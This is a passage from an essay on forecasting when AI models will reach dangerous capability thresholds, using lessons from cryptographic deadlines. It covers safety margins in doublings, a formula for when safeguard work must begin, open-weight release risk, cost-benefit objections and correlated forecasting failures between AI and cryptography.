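A deadline with a safety margin carries over best, because it can protect people even when the forecast behind it is poor, as NIST's 2013 deadline did for 1,024-bit signatures. For AI, the margin should be measured in doublings instead of years. In January 2026, METR's revised data supported time-horizon forecasts for November ranging from 19 to 89 hours, depending on the year the trend started from. Covering that difference alone required a margin of about two doublings.

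AI safeguards should be due on a set date or when a model reaches an alert level on a test, whichever comes first. The developer should define the threshold when it sets the date and keep that definition, because earlier forecasts can't be scored once a company rewrites the threshold. NIST postponed its 2010 deadline openly, so anyone can still score the original.

Extrapolating records works for AI too, but only over about a year. Brent's line stayed accurate for nine years, while METR's 2025 trend was clearly too slow within 20 months. AI forecasters find out sooner that they are wrong and can fit the line again. They should publish trends fitted from several starting years and plan around the fastest, because recent forecasts have mostly erred by underestimating progress, which is the more dangerous mistake.

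AI records, like factoring records, can also stand for years because little effort goes into beating them. This rarely happens in programming, where companies compete to set records, but few organisations pay for eight-week laboratory trials with novices. If nobody repeats the 2025 trial, its result will stand for years, as the RSA-768 record did, and some readers will mistake that for a limit on what AI can do. Every record should therefore be reported with its date and the amount of effort that went into it.

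Once one developer has built a model with a dangerous ability, a cost model can help estimate when others will be able to afford one. It can't predict when the first will appear, because cryptanalysts calculate an attack's cost from the number of steps it takes, and nobody can count the steps between today's models and an ability that none of them has. Suppose the first dangerous model costs $1 billion to train. If better algorithms cut the cost threefold a year, another group could train an equally capable model for $10 million after 4.2 years. At sixfold a year it would take 2.6 years, and cheaper chips would shorten both times. Governments could use such an estimate to decide how long they can rely on supervising a handful of companies.

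Resource estimates transfer less well. People who forecast quantum attacks have the algorithm and are waiting for a machine that can run it. AI forecasters can already test the machine, but they have no agreed list of the skills that would be enough to cause a catastrophe. They can still break the task into parts, as the laboratory trial did, and watch the hardest part that remains. However, someone could find a new way to develop a weapon that skips that part, much as researchers kept finding more efficient methods of breaking RSA-2048, which cut the estimated number of qubits needed a thousandfold in 13 years.

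Forecasters can use base rates of surprise to decide how much to allow for one, but not to predict when it will happen, and the rates depend heavily on the comparison group. Sevilla and Riedel cite a study of 37 technology trends that found a clear jump in 32% of them. Because some of the trends are very long, this works out to only 0.1% per trend per year. The post-quantum submissions that survived NIST's first round failed at about 6% a year. Over five years, the first rate gives a 0.5% chance of a surprise and the second gives a 27% chance.

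The low rate better fits a broad index of AI ability, which averages many skills, though AI changes much faster than most of the 37 technologies did. The high rate is probably a better guide to safeguards, because a filter, like a cipher, fails all at once when somebody finds a single trick that gets past it. A developer that relies on one filter should therefore expect surprises more often than the smooth capability charts suggest.

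Expert surveys carry over with their faults, but they are still the only method for skills with no series of past results. They work better when participants first see the latest test scores and answer some questions that will resolve within a year. The spread of the answers is often more useful than the median, because a single deadline set at the median would serve neither urgent nor long-term preparations. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, but that he couldn't rule it out within nine months. He concluded that governments should hedge against an early arrival while also building treaties and institutions that may take many years.

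### How early the work must begin

Suppose, for example, that a dangerous threshold lies at ten times today's time horizon. The horizon would have to double about 3.32 times to reach it, because 2^3.32 is about 10. That would take 13.3 months at four months per doubling, or 23.3 months at seven.

Two things then have to come off. One is an allowance for a jump ahead of the trend. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's line for hacking ability, so seven months is a reasonable figure. The other is the time needed to build and test the safeguards, here nine months. If d is the doubling time, k the ratio between the threshold and today's level, j the jump and s the safeguard time, work must begin within

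d × log₂ k − j − s

months. At a seven-month doubling time, the answer is 23.3 − 7 − 9, or 7.3 months from now. At four months it is 13.3 − 7 − 9, which is −2.7. Counting from early December 2026, the work should have started in mid-September.

The size of the jump matters as much as the speed of the trend. Epoch AI's 90% range for Mythos was three to 13 months.

| Jump allowed for | Start, if doubling takes 4 months | Start, if doubling takes 7 months |
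|---|---|---|
| None | In 4.3 months | In 14.3 months |
| 3 months | In 1.3 months | In 11.3 months |
| 7 months | 2.7 months ago | In 7.3 months |
| 13 months | 8.7 months ago | In 1.3 months |

A developer that is 2.7 months late can try to finish the safeguards in 6.3 months instead of nine, or delay the model's release by 2.7 months. Delaying release protects the public from misuse by customers, but doesn't prevent theft or misuse inside the company.

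The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how capable its model is now. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12, or 3.6 doublings. That is more than the distance to the threshold in the example. With so wide a range, a model measured at a tenth of the dangerous level might already have passed it. Better measurement would therefore help this developer more than a better trend line.

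### When a model can't be recalled

Mosca's inequality can be adapted to AI. The migration time becomes the time needed to put safeguards in place, and the break becomes the arrival of the dangerous capability. The data lifetime is harder to translate.

When people can use a model only through the developer's own servers, the developer can respond to a newly discovered danger the same day by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. Once the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, anyone can keep a copy, remove its safeguards and improve it with later tools. People who download a model can wait for better ways to use it, much as attackers who collect encrypted data wait for a machine that can decrypt it.

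The data lifetime then becomes the time from a model's release until other defences would make its help harmless. In biology, those defences might include screening of DNA orders and faster vaccine production. Let X be that time, let Y be the time until the developer stops releasing models of this kind without adequate protection, and let Z be the time until outsiders could turn such a copy into something dangerous. People are exposed if

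X + Y > Z.

Suppose the outside defences need three years and the developer needs nine months to change its release policy. The last unprotected copy then has to stay harmless for 3.75 years from today. If the model were available only through the developer's servers, it would have to stay harmless for only nine months. Z is also shorter for each new release, because a stronger model needs less improvement to become dangerous.

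Anyone who steals a closed model's weights also gets a permanent copy, so a developer that sets X to zero is assuming that nobody will steal them.

### Objections

Retiring a key early costs an organisation some money and causes some inconvenience, but delaying AI could do far more harm. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, a 13-year margin like the one for 1,024-bit signatures would lead to nearly 80 million preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like Russian roulette. Considering the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

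A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that the calculation counts people's quality-adjusted life years but omits much of what they want, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. But someone who accepts Bostrom's values can still use the method, because the harm from delay changes only the size of the margin.

Let E be the cost of having safeguards ready a month too early, and L the cost of having them ready a month too late. Let p be the chance that the threshold arrives before the planned date. Moving that date back a month saves E if the threshold has not yet arrived and costs L if it has. The two balance when pL = (1 − p)E, so the best plan accepts

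p = E / (E + L).

If being a month late does 20 times as much harm as being a month early, the developer should accept about a 5% chance of being late. If it does only twice as much harm, the acceptable chance rises to a third, and the developer needs a smaller safety margin. Preparing safeguards is much cheaper than stopping development, so the same forecast can justify starting on safeguards now and pausing development much later or not at all.

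Bostrom also finds that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly. A brief pause has to be well timed, so knowing how close a model is to the threshold matters more.

Another objection is that AI has nothing like a checked factorisation, so its forecasters can't learn from their errors as cryptanalysts could. This is largely right for biological weapons, since the only conclusive test would be a crime, but it is less convincing for hacking. The objection also overstates how much of cryptanalysis rests on checked answers. More than a third of the broken submissions that Bernstein counted had been broken only by estimates of the computation an attack would need, and NIST still had to decide what to do about them. Forecasters in both fields can agree in advance which result would change their minds, as the biosecurity panel did when it said how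 a trial with 25% success would change its estimate of the risk.

The hardest objection to answer is that the sample is small and skewed toward memorable cases. It covers a few factoring series, a handful of hash functions and some famous failures, and people remember RSA because it lasted so long and SIKE because it collapsed so fast. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson and Sherry (2022) complained that bold claims about algorithmic progress had often relied on inadequate data or narrow problems. They instead examined 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, and found that nearly half of algorithm families had barely improved, while about one in seven had gained far more than hardware had. With that much variation, the history of factoring can't supply an error rate for AI.

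Factoring also has far fewer researchers and much less money than AI. More contributors may make a trend smoother, but progress may also slow when funding runs short.

Some of the evidence avoids selection bias. Bernstein followed every submission to the first round, including the obscure ones, and nearly half of them failed. Arguing for margins also requires less evidence than making a numerical prediction, because the argument depends only on good forecasters sometimes missing by years, which even a few cases can show.

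### When both kinds of forecast fail together

Until recently, forecasters could accurately predict how long a cipher would last without predicting AI progress. They implicitly assumed that the supply of expert attention would grow slowly. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) estimates that the field has only a few thousand active researchers, based on the roughly 2,300 papers submitted to its main archive in 2025. AI agents now add to the supply of expert attention, at a rate that depends on AI progress. According to Anthropic, language models went in one year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed.

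Old schemes are already receiving some of the additional attention. AI Frontiers reports that in August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, the oldest post-quantum encryption scheme, which had survived for nearly 50 years. Preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below the security level that NIST requires. A forecaster relying on age alone would have rated McEliece among the safest choices.

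Forecasting errors are more likely to occur together when they share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progress will be much faster than forecast and a 10% chance that an important cipher will fall much earlier than forecast. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But if fast AI progress raises the chance of an early break to 50%, and the chance is 5.6% otherwise, the chance of both errors is 5%, even though the overall chance of an early break is still 10%.

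The two failures would also make each other worse. AI developers use encryption and digital signatures to protect their models' weights and control who can log in. A sudden advance that broke one of these schemes would make a powerful model easier to steal when protecting it mattered most. Planners should therefore use the same assumptions about AI progress in both forecasts, and plan for both dates arriving earlier than expected.

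Asking several experts or running several checks protects less than it used to. zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic software, warns that shared models and tools can make supposedly independent checks fail together. Two teams that use the same model to look for flaws may miss the same flaw.

Cryptanalysis can give AI forecasters a series of results that others can verify. Schneier describes CryptanalysisBench, which tests models against historical algorithms and can confirm practical attacks automatically. AI Frontiers points out that developers can also train models on weakened ciphers of increasing difficulty, since the model either recovers the key or fails. Models will therefore probably improve at cryptanalysis sooner than at skills whose results are slow to check, which makes the series unrepresentative of AI progress in general. A jump in cryptanalysis would be an early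 warning about hacking and mathematics, but weak evidence about laboratory biology.

The series would be much more informative if companies also published their failed attempts. Without those, forecasters see only the schemes that were broken and can't calculate a failure rate. CIRG has asked companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic has reported finding no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream unstructured lattices, and CIRG already counts this as evidence in those systems' favour.

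Green argued in July that AI had become good at cryptanalysis at almost the best possible time, because organisations were already replacing their public-key algorithms. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, usually paired with an older algorithm (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Recorded traffic protected by such a pair stays secret until someone breaks both algorithms. Confidence in that protection depends on forecasts about AI and quantum hardware, and faster AI progress could bring both forecast dates forward.
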